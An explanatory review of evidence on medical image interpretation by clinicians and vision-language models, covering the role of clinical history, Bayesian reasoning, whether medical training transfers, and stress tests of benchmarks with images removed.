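
Wrong clinical information can make a report less accurate. In *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had two consultants each report on the CT scans of 50 consecutive patients before and after seeing the request. The consultants changed 19 of the 100 reports. Of the 15 changed reports that the researchers followed up, 10 had become more accurate and 5 less accurate. In 3 of those 5, the information on the request was wrong.

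In a 1993 study by Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, four radiologists read 50 chest X-rays of children, looking for signs of bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The researchers deliberately paired some of the less clear-cut films with a false history, so a healthy child's film might be labelled "bronchiolitis". When the history suggested bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of it on normal films, and with more confidence. On films of children who had the disease, the history made no significant difference. Overall, the suggestive history led to more false alarms and slightly worse performance.

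Doubilet and Herman (1981) found that a suggestive history helped readers detect abnormalities but also led them to report some that weren't there. The study used only seven chest X-rays, which contained eight subtle abnormalities. Readers detected 38% of these when the history was unrelated and 84% when it hinted at the abnormality. They also made nine false-positive reports, all of findings the history had suggested. Whether a history helps overall depends on how often it suggests the right finding.

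### The same finding in two patients

A reader who was never swayed by the history would still need it to work out what a finding means, because the meaning depends on the pre-test probability, the probability of a disease before the current test result is known.

This example returns to the opacity, using invented numbers. An X-ray shows an opacity in 80% of people with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and no opacity in 90% of people without it (its specificity). One patient feels well and is having an X-ray before a routine operation, and the doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 5%. The other is the 68-year-old from the earlier example, this time with a fever and a cough, and the doctor puts the probability at 50%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients of each kind.

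| | Pre-test probability 5% | Pre-test probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 50 | 500 |
| Of these, with an opacity (80%) | 40 | 400 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 950 | 500 |
| Of these, with an opacity (10%) | 95 | 50 |
| All patients with an opacity | 135 | 450 |
| Probability of pneumonia if there is an opacity | 40 / 135 = 30% | 400 / 450 = 89% |

This is Bayes' theorem. If p is the pre-test probability, then

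P(disease | finding) = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

This gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30, for the first patient and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89, for the second.

A clear film also leaves the two patients with different probabilities of pneumonia. Among 1,000 patients like the first, 10 with pneumonia and 855 without it have no opacity, so a clear film lowers the probability to about 1%. Among 1,000 like the second, 100 with pneumonia and 450 without it have no opacity, so the probability is still 18%. A doctor might reasonably treat the second patient despite the clear film.

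The benchmark question "Is there an opacity?" has the same answer for both patients with an opacity. Asking "Does this patient have pneumonia?" with only the film has a similar problem, because the pre-test probability is then the proportion of patients in the test set who have pneumonia. If half of the films in a benchmark come from patients with pneumonia, a model that answers "yes" whenever it sees an opacity will be right in 89% of those answers. Among patients like the first, the same model, reading the films equally well, would be right in only 30% of them.

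The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same whatever the reader knows, but the bronchiolitis experiment suggests they don't. Suppose a history of fever and cough makes the radiologist more willing to report an opacity, which raises sensitivity to 90% but lowers specificity to 70%. At a pre-test probability of 50%, a reported opacity now means a 75% chance of pneumonia (450 out of 600) instead of 89%. A treating doctor who takes the report as independent evidence and adds the fever and cough to it counts those symptoms twice.

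This is a good argument for reading an image without the history first, and it supports benchmarks that test image reading separately. But a reader who starts without the history may miss things. In the study of children's X-rays, giving readers the history after their first look did not significantly improve detection.

### When tissue alone can't settle the diagnosis

Pathologists can often make a diagnosis without the history. Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues (2009), in *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, sent ten pathologists slides of 99 suspicious pigmented skin lesions, each either a mole or a melanoma. The pathologists made a diagnosis from the slide alone, then revised it as they received more information in four steps: the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, the dermatologist's diagnosis, a photograph, and a magnified image of the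 skin surface. At least seven of the ten agreed on the diagnosis for 89 of the 99 lesions from the slide alone.

The history mattered for the harder cases. All ten pathologists agreed on 36 lesions at the start and 51 at the end, and each changed an average of seven diagnoses. More than half of the changes came as soon as they learned the patient's age and sex and the lesion's site. For example, three pathologists diagnosed melanoma from the slide of a lesion on a 20-year-old woman's leg, but all ten called it benign once they had the full information. The study had no independent proof of which diagnoses were right, so it shows that history increases agreement among pathologists but not that it makes them more accurate.

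Some bone tumours can't be diagnosed from tissue alone. *Datasets for the reporting of primary tumour in bone* (Bovée, Webster and colleagues, 2022) sets an international standard for pathology reports that makes imaging findings a required item. For example, whether a cartilage tumour in a finger or toe bone is benign or malignant may depend only on whether it has broken through the bone's hard outer layer. A radiograph can show this, but the small fragments in a biopsy may not.

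Location can also change the diagnosis. Two cartilage tumours may look alike under the microscope, but pathologists call one in a long bone of the arm or leg an "atypical cartilaginous tumour" and one in the pelvis a "chondrosarcoma, grade 1". The limb tumour doesn't spread to other organs and surgeons can treat it locally, while the pelvic tumour has a worse outlook and needs more aggressive treatment. A benchmark question that shows only a patch of this tissue therefore has no single correct diagnosis. A recent fracture can also make a tumour look more aggressive than it is, and the drug denosumab removes many of the giant cells by which pathologists recognise a giant-cell tumour.

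Inflammatory skin disease poses a related problem because the skin reacts to many diseases in only a few ways that a microscope can distinguish. *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* warns that a biopsy sent without an adequate history may lead to serious mistakes. *Skin Biopsy in the Context of Dermatological Diagnosis* covers 6,720 routine biopsies of all kinds. Pathologists offered no specific diagnosis in 11.2% of cases and two or more in another 5.5%.

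Lall and Haroon (2026), in *Inflammatory Dermatoses*, audited 43 inflammatory skin biopsies that pathologists and dermatologists at an English hospital had discussed together. The microscopic descriptions met the national standard in all 43, yet the discussion led to a new diagnosis in 6. In one case, the pathologist had reported an eczema-like inflammation, but the group favoured a form of lupus, an autoimmune disease, after reviewing the patient's history and the look of the rash. In another, the group found an apparent benign growth more consistent with granuloma annulare, an inflammatory condition. Hospitals tend to choose difficult cases for such meetings, so discussion would presumably change a smaller share of diagnoses among ordinary biopsies. Only 8 of the 43 request forms gave both the appearance of the lesion and how long the patient had had it.

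### What clinicians ask

Studies of clinicians' questions show roughly how often they want to know what a finding means and how often they want to know what to do. One systematic review, *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), pooled 7,012 questions from 11 studies in which interviewers spoke briefly to clinicians after each patient's visit. The clinicians raised about one question for every two patients. Of these questions, 34% concerned drug treatment and 24% concerned the possible causes of a symptom, physical finding or test result. Images are only one source of such findings, so they can account for only part of the 24%.

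*A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (2000) sorted 1,396 questions from primary care into 64 types. Coders agreed with one another only 55% of the time, so the categories are not exact. The most common type, at 11%, was questions about the drug of choice for a condition. Questions about the cause of a symptom and the right test to order came next, at 8% each.

The mix of questions also depends on whom clinicians ask. *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions* covers questions that family doctors in Australia and New Zealand asked one another online. *What do primary care providers want to know when caring for patients* covers electronic consultations with specialists about frail patients, and *Evaluation of the First Year(s) of Physicians Collaboration* covers a Dutch platform on which family doctors consult specialists of all kinds. Graever, Karunananthan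 and colleagues (2025), in *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?*, compared two services in Rio de Janeiro, one on WhatsApp and one on a website. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, collected questions that clinicians chose to ask AI chatbots.

| Who received the questions | Size of the sample | Diagnosis | Treatment or management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other family doctors, online | 204 questions | 29% | 43% (treatment only) |
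| Specialists, about frail patients | 97 questions | 22% | 75% |
| Specialists on the Dutch platform | 3,674 cases | 51% | 33% non-drug treatment, 28% drugs (some cases had both) |
| A cardiologist in Rio, by WhatsApp | 278 questions | 73% | 23% |
| Cardiologists in Rio, through a website | 68 questions | 9% | 87% |
| AI chatbots | 1,571 comparisons of two answers | About a fifth | About a third |

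Between a fifth and a half of the questions concern diagnosis, and between a third and three-quarters concern treatment or management. These ranges exclude the two Rio services, which differ from each other more than from anything else in the table. Most of the chatbot questions on neither topic asked for general medical knowledge.

None of these studies sampled only questions that arise from an image, and the share of diagnostic questions seems to rise when a doctor has an image to show. Nearly all of the diagnostic questions on WhatsApp were about an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that the doctor could photograph and send. On the Dutch platform, 72% of dermatology cases included a question about diagnosis, compared with 51% of cases overall. Someone who expects doctors to show pictures to a VLM as they would to a colleague could fairly argue that image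 questions are closer to that use than the overall figures suggest.

A request to interpret a test is often part of a larger decision. In 37 of the 278 WhatsApp exchanges, the cardiologist's answer dealt with whether a patient was fit for surgery or exercise. Graever and colleagues also describe a common situation in which a patient has typical chest pain, risk factors for heart disease and a normal ECG. "Normal" would correctly answer a question about the tracing, but the family doctor would also need advice about the chest pain. Trip Database's *What clinicians are really trying to find out* (2026) describes similar needs among about 19,000 questions to its search service, but gives no percentages. Many clinicians wanted to know how existing evidence applied to a particular patient, such as one who was pregnant or had kidney disease, and some asked what to do when local and national guidance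 differed.

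## Does training on medical images improve answers to other medical questions?

Clinicians often ask about treatment, but developers train medical VLMs mostly on images paired with captions or short questions. This training could still improve answers about treatment through transfer, where skill gained on one task carries over to another. For example, a model trained on thousands of chest X-rays might also get better at deciding whether a 68-year-old with a lung opacity needs antibiotics. Researchers can test for transfer by comparing medical models with general ones, but the result depends heavily on which models they compare.

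### Comparing a medical model with its own base

Gu and colleagues report that GPT-5, a general model, scored 58.9% on PMC-VQA, while LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, scored 6.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so LLaVA-Med probably often failed to answer in the required format. GPT-5 is also much newer, so we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about how medical training affected LLaVA-Med.

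In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by comparing each medical model with its base model, the general model it was developed from. The two have the same design and size, and differ only in the additional medical training. Two of the pairs were VLMs (LLaVA-Med with an early version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo with Open-Flamingo), and the other seven were text-only.

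A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so the team chose prompts for each model separately. They combined 11 ways of laying out a question with 10 sets of three worked examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on a separate set of questions. They then measured the difference in accuracy over the n test questions,

Δ = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − gᵢ)

where mᵢ is 1 if the medical model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and gᵢ is the same for the general model. To allow for chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated Δ each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these values excluded zero, and otherwise a tie.

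The table gives the results for the two medical VLMs on eight sets of image questions.

| Medical model | Worked examples in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | None | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| LLaVA-Med | Three | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Med-Flamingo | None | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Med-Flamingo | Three | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Without worked examples, the medical VLMs won 1 of 16 comparisons. They won 10 of 16 when the team chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any lead as a win. A developer who tests a new medical model this way could easily report a benefit that doesn't exist.

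The ties are weaker evidence than they look, because five of the eight question sets are exam subjects with only 25 test questions each. Each question in those sets accounts for four percentage points, so the tests could easily miss a real improvement. The study found no benefit from medical training, but it can't rule out a modest one.

The seven text-only medical models did worse. With three worked examples, they won 12.1% of their comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Results for the same pair of models can also change with the prompt. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that medical models beat general ones on every reasoning dataset, and gives ClinicalCamel-70B against LLaMA-2-70B as one example. When Jeong and colleagues tested the same two models, ClinicalCamel showed some significant gains without worked examples, but with three examples it won on no dataset and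 lost on 36.4%.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical training mainly prepares a model for later fine-tuning. After each medical model and its base model were fine-tuned on the same questions, the medical VLMs still showed little or no advantage. The text-only medical models gained an average of 1.6% on exam-style questions, but did no better than their base models on questions about clinical notes, which are closer to a doctor's daily work. Without fine-tuning, and with three worked examples, the text-only medical models lost 56.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes and won 26.7%.

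Newer medical text models may do better. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, calls the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma's results encouraging, although most of the medical models it compared did worse than general ones. It attributes the weaker results partly to outdated base models and partly to training on journal articles instead of patient records. Developers could fix both problems, so the poor results of earlier medical models don't mean that medical training must fail.

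### Between radiology and pathology

If training on medical images teaches a model something general about disease, a model trained on X-rays should have an advantage on microscope slides. The best evidence comes from *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, in which Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models from the CLIP family. These models match images with text but do not write answers, so the experiment covers only image recognition.

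MedCLIP learned from radiology images, PLIP from pathology images and the original CLIP from images across the internet. The team froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its image features, a method called linear probing. One task was to detect disease on chest X-rays, and another to detect cancer in lymph node slides. The scores are areas under the ROC curve multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

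| Model | Earlier training | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Radiology | 89.8 | 93.4 |
| PLIP | Pathology | 53.2 | 99.1 |
| CLIP | General | 76.6 | 95.4 |

Each medical model did best in its own field and worse than general CLIP in the other. MedCLIP scored 13 points higher than CLIP on chest X-rays, a large lead, so radiology training clearly helped with X-rays. But it scored 2 points lower than CLIP on the pathology slides, so there is no sign that the training helped there.

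PLIP's result on chest X-rays needs more caution. When the team used LoRA to adjust the image encoder, PLIP scored 52.88, exactly the same as before any training on the task. That looks more like a failed training run than a real limit. With the same method, general CLIP reached 85.7 on chest X-rays, compared with 90.4 for MedCLIP, and came within a tenth of a point of PLIP on the slides. A general model can therefore make up much of the difference with modest training on the task.

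Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med on question answering. The table shows accuracy on closed questions, mostly yes/no, before fine-tuning and after the more effective of two fine-tuning methods. FairVLMed consists of questions about images of the back of the eye, a type not included in LLaVA-Med's medical training.

| Questions | LLaVA-Med, before | LLaVA, before | LLaVA-Med, after | LLaVA, after |
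|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 62.2% | 52.6% | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| SLAKE | 57.7% | 63.9% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| PathVQA | 57.4% | 54.7% | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| FairVLMed | 64.7% | 45.4% | 84.6% | 84.2% |

Fine-tuning on a dataset raised scores by 13 to 39 points, after which LLaVA and LLaVA-Med were within a point of each other on every dataset except VQA-RAD. On the eye images, LLaVA-Med led by 19 points before fine-tuning and the gap was 0.4 points afterward. The initial lead looks like transfer to a new kind of image, though part of it may have come from the form of LLaVA's answers, since LLaVA scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

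These gains show how quickly a general model can learn a particular benchmark, though perhaps partly through shortcuts.

### Larger gains on familiar benchmarks

LLaVA-Med dates from 2023, and newer medical models have done better against general ones. In *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven benchmarks. Lingshu, a medical model, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general one, can be compared at equal size because both come in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

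| Benchmark | Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 80.3% | 60.7% | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| PathVQA | 71.9% | 62.1% | 76.1% | 65.7% |
| MMMU (medical part) | 63.9% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| PMC-VQA | 52.1% | 44.2% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| OmniMedVQA | 64.4% | 60.7% | 76.6% | 63.8% |
| VQA-RAD | 65.7% | 62.6% | 63.0% | 70.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 25.1% | 23.1% | 31.1% | 28.9% |

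The smaller Lingshu beat the smaller Qwen on all seven benchmarks. The larger Lingshu beat the larger Qwen on five but scored more than 7 points lower on each of the other two. Medical training seems to have helped the small model more consistently, perhaps because the larger general model already had more of the relevant knowledge.

Lingshu's lead also varies by benchmark. The smaller version led by almost 20 points on SLAKE and 10 on PathVQA, but by only 2 on MedXpertQA, which includes treatment questions, and that small lead could be due to chance. SLAKE and PathVQA are familiar material for many medical models, and both versions of Lingshu fell behind their general counterparts on the less familiar images in D'Cunha and colleagues' MMBU. Lingshu's advantage therefore may not extend to new images, let alone to new kinds of question.

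Liu and colleagues also split the questions into those that test understanding and those that require reasoning. They concluded that models are weaker at reasoning, but most of the reasoning scores in their tables are higher than the corresponding understanding scores. On MedXpertQA, every model's overall score is also higher than both its reasoning score and its understanding score, which is impossible if each question belongs to one of the two groups.

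### From the image to a treatment plan

Asking several questions about the same cases is a better way to study the steps between reading an image and treating a patient. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* with 203 real bone and joint cases from eight hospitals. Senior specialists wrote the reference diagnoses, treatment plans and explanations. The team also took 230 text-only questions from Chinese medical examinations.

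The 11 VLMs in the study scored between 20% and 40% when choosing among five diagnoses for an X-ray, CT or MRI image, where guessing would give 20%. But GPT-4o scored 95.0% on multiple-choice questions about written clinical notes. When the models received the history, examination findings and images together and had to write their own diagnosis or treatment plan, even the best two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored below 60%.

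The best VLMs scored higher on full diagnosis than on image reading, even though the diagnosis task was not multiple choice, probably because the written history contained much of the answer. To test whether the models used the images at all, Wang and colleagues paired case histories with images of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder MRI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the mismatch in 35.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 8.8% and Qwen2-VL in 1.0%. A correct diagnosis from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it can read the image.

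Some questions in the study remained difficult even when a radiologist had already read the images. When the team gave text-only models the radiologist's report in place of the images, DeepSeek-R1, a general model, got 70.0% of the diagnoses right but only 53.3% of the treatment plans. The reports may have given away some of the diagnoses, but a treatment plan also requires knowledge of the patient's circumstances and the available options, which better image reading would not have supplied.

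Medical VLMs such as LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo scored only 0% to 15% on the open questions. These results are a good reason not to use these models for treatment decisions, but they don't show whether medical training helped or harmed them. The medical models were mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, and Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for every model and did not test the medical models' base models.

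### Comparing two visits

A doctor who sees an opacity on today's X-ray will want to know whether it was there last year. If training on single images transfers well, medical models should be good at comparing X-rays over time, because the task uses the same kind of image and many of the same findings. *TEMMED-BENCH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of chest X-rays taken at different visits.

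GPT-4o wrote 2,000 yes/no questions from radiologists' reports in which every sentence described a change or its absence. For example, it turned "Stable pulmonary edema" into "Is the pulmonary edema in the patient stable?" The questions had roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. A human reviewer checked them all and corrected the 214 that did not ask about change.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
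|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General | 79.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | General | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 57.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Medical | 53.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 50.4% |
| HealthGPT | Medical | 46.3% |

All three medical models scored close to 50%. The paper's opening chart appears to show these results beside scores on questions about single visits, where LLaVA-Med scored 75.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 71.2%. By those figures, both models did much worse when they had to compare two X-rays, and LLaVA-Med went from slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 to slightly behind it. The single-visit questions come from a different collection, so having to compare X-rays may not explain the whole drop.

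LLaVA-Med's result has a simpler explanation than a lack of medical skill. Jeong and colleagues point out that neither the version they tested nor its base model was trained with several images at once. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med tended to answer "yes" whenever it couldn't work out the answer, which gives about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The test therefore shows that skill with one X-ray doesn't automatically carry over to two, but it can't show whether the medical training, the original design or both were responsible.

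The general models also varied greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than guessing, and GPT-5.1 scored 20 points lower than the older and smaller o4-mini. The questions were answerable, since o4-mini got almost four-fifths of them right. It evidently used both X-rays, because its accuracy fell to 59.2% when the researchers replaced the earlier film with a random one and to 54.2% when they replaced the current one.

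HealthGPT's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 69.9% when the researchers also showed it a similar pair of X-rays from their collection, together with the radiologist's report. But it scored 68.4% with that example alone, without seeing the X-rays that the question was about. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the example's report rather than from better comparison of the patient's X-rays.

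### Where medical training has a clear advantage

Medical models have done much better at writing chest X-ray reports. Gu and colleagues compared nine models on reports from MIMIC-CXR, and the medical model MedVERSA scored well ahead of the others. The main measure was RadCliQ, which combines several ways of comparing a generated report with the radiologist's. Lower RadCliQ scores are better, so the table gives the inverse, for which higher is better. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings in the two reports match.

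| Model | Type | Inverse RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVERSA | Medical | 1.103 | 0.273 |
| MAIRA-2 | Medical | 0.694 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.670 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 0.648 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | General | 0.628 | 0.140 |

MedVERSA led on both measures, and its RadGraph score was almost twice GPT-5's. This is good evidence that specialised development can greatly improve performance on the task it targets. But training in the right specialty is evidently not enough by itself, because MAIRA-2, which also specialises in chest X-rays, was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o on the main measure and behind all three general models on RadGraph.

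Part of MedVERSA's lead may also be due to style. Both measures give higher scores to reports that resemble the one a particular radiologist wrote, including in what that radiologist chose to mention, so a general model could lose marks for describing the X-ray correctly but differently. This might help explain why GPT-5 scored below the older GPT-4o here despite doing much better on the NEJM and JAMA cases. The scores for MedVERSA and MAIRA-2 also come from a public leaderboard, whereas Gu and colleagues ran the newer general models themselves, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

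### General chatbots and dedicated medical tools in 2026

In 2026, two studies compared general chatbots with tools designed for doctors and reached opposite conclusions. The first, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Ido Wolf, an oncologist, says in The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* that it used 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 500 tasks that test agreement with doctors' judgement, and 100 real questions from clinicians.

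The general models scored highest in all three parts. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The differences were larger for open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. In their study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They judged answers in their own specialties without knowing which tool had written them. For accuracy, each tool's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

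OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed it. OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among doctors who had no account with the company. Raters also tended to consider longer answers more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons.

The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues note that the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. The grading also differed. In the *Nature Medicine* study, 12 doctors from one institution scored the answers one at a time against set criteria. Simon Spichak, who reported on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, says there are too few independent evaluations and too little evidence on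 whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

Neither study can settle whether training on images helps, because both used only text and the medical tools differ from the chatbots in how they find sources and present answers, as well as in training. Even the strongest general models of late 2026 scored low on images in D'Cunha and colleagues' tests.

### Three ways to explain a missing benefit

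When a medical model does no better than its base model, the medical training may have added nothing useful or something too narrow for the test to detect, or the base model may already have learned the material.

The level of the scores helps to separate these explanations. If the base model's training already covered the material, both models should score well. This overlap is plausible for text models, because most of the medical ones that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and general models' training data often includes it too. General models also improve quickly. In their 2025 paper, Jeong and colleagues note that LLaMA-3-8B, a general model, outscored MediTron-70B, a medical model almost nine times its size, on a public leaderboard of medical questions.

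Prior knowledge is a poor explanation for the early VLMs' results. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA and LLaVA-Med scored between 45% and 65% on closed questions, most of which could be answered correctly half the time by guessing. The base model can't have known much of the material, and the medical training added little that the model could use. LLaVA's large gains from fine-tuning don't prove that it already knew the material either, because it could have learned the answers, or shortcuts to them, from the fine-tuning questions.

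But training on medical images does help with some tasks. MedCLIP's features were much better than CLIP's for chest X-rays, and MedVERSA's reports matched radiologists' far more closely than GPT-5's did. The best explanation is that the models learned something narrow, since MedCLIP's advantage disappeared on pathology slides. That would also explain why Lingshu had large leads on some familiar benchmarks but fell behind on newer image collections.

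A more direct test would give a medical model and the exact base model it was trained from two versions of each case, one with the image and one with an accurate written description of it, and ask both models what to do for the patient. If the medical model did better only with the image, its training would have improved its image reading but not its judgement about treatment. If it also did better with the written description, it would have learned something clinically useful beyond how to read images. None of the comparisons above included this test with matched pairs of models, so transfer from medical images to treatment decisions remains unproven.

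## Can the questions be answered without the image?

A model can score higher on image questions without reading images better, because the wording of a question, its answer options or the patient's history may give the answer away. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions without the images. Several teams did so in 2025 and 2026, and most leading models still answered far more questions correctly than they would have by guessing.

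### Journal cases with the images removed

Gu and colleagues published a series of such checks, which they call stress tests, in September 2025. A version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, when Topol (2026), one of the researchers, called the models "not ready". The table gives the 2025 results for the NEJM and JAMA cases, with and without their images.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
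|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

GPT-5's score fell 13.3 points on NEJM when the images were removed, but only 3.7 on JAMA. This is consistent with the ratings of clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks and judged that the text of a JAMA case is mostly enough to answer the question.

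The 13.3-point difference measures only what the image adds to the text. The history and the image often point to the same diagnosis, and a model may be able to use either, so these results don't show that GPT-5 ignores an image when it has one.

Even that figure is a net effect. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams and sorted each model's answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. If p₁₀ is the share right only with the image and p₀₁ the share right only without it, accuracy falls by p₁₀ − p₀₁ when the images are removed. For example, if a model gets 20% of the questions right only with the image and 10% right only without it, its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

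### Cases whose text gives almost nothing away

The 175 NEJM items that have almost no clues in their text, and that clinicians agreed require the image, are a harder test. With five options, a model guessing without the image should get about 20%, or 35 questions. GPT-5 got 37.7% without the images, or 66 questions, which is too large a difference to be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. With the images, GPT-5 got 66.3%.

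GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often declined to answer. The benchmark counts a refusal as an error, but a doctor who forgot to attach the X-ray would much prefer a refusal to a guess.

Gu and colleagues then altered the answer options to look for the cues. When they shuffled the order, GPT-5's text-only score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's didn't change. They conclude that some models rely on the position of the answer. The evidence is weak, because GPT-5 answered only ten fewer questions correctly after the shuffle. With images, it answered eight more correctly, which they attribute partly to chance.

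Replacing the wrong options with ones from other cases, while keeping the correct answer, had a much clearer effect. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Wrong options replaced | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

GPT-5 without the image did no better than guessing when all four wrong options were replaced. The cue must therefore have been in the original combination of options. That combination may have appeared in GPT-5's training data, or comparing the options may help identify the answer, as when four of five diagnoses are variants of the same disease.

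The right-hand column is good evidence that GPT-5 also uses the images. When the options came from unrelated cases, the image raised its accuracy from 20.0% to 90.9%. This may not take much skill, since it is easy to rule out a brain tumour when the picture shows a rash. GPT-5 did much worse with the original options, which are presumably more alike.

In another variant, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's text-only score rose by about 5 points, the gain expected from guessing among four options instead of five. GPT-5 evidently ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer, although it was the most honest choice without the image.

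### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues extended the check to four models and six benchmarks in March 2026. They define a mirage score,

mirage score = A₀ / A₁ × 100%

where A₁ is a model's accuracy with the images and A₀ is its image-removed accuracy. On Gu and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 has a mirage score of 84% on NEJM, 96% on JAMA and 57% on the 175 items that need the image. The four models that Asadi and colleagues tested (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) had average mirage scores of 70% to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

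The mirage score does not correct for guessing. For VQA-RAD, the team used only yes/no questions, so a model that got 70% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%. This may partly explain why the mirage scores on medical benchmarks were so high. Subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio, (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c). For GPT-5 on the 175 items, this lowers the ratio from 57% to 38%.

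Asadi and colleagues also report that the models' accuracy without images was always larger than the amount the images added, which would put every mirage score above 50%. Their own counts elsewhere in the paper don't quite support this. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images used in biological research, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, for a mirage score of 47%. GPT-5.1's mirage score was 71%.

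What testers tell the model also affects its accuracy without the image. Asadi and colleagues normally left out the image without mentioning it. In a separate run, they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, and its accuracy fell in most categories of question. They suggest that a model that isn't told behaves as if it had an image, and so draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. But the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

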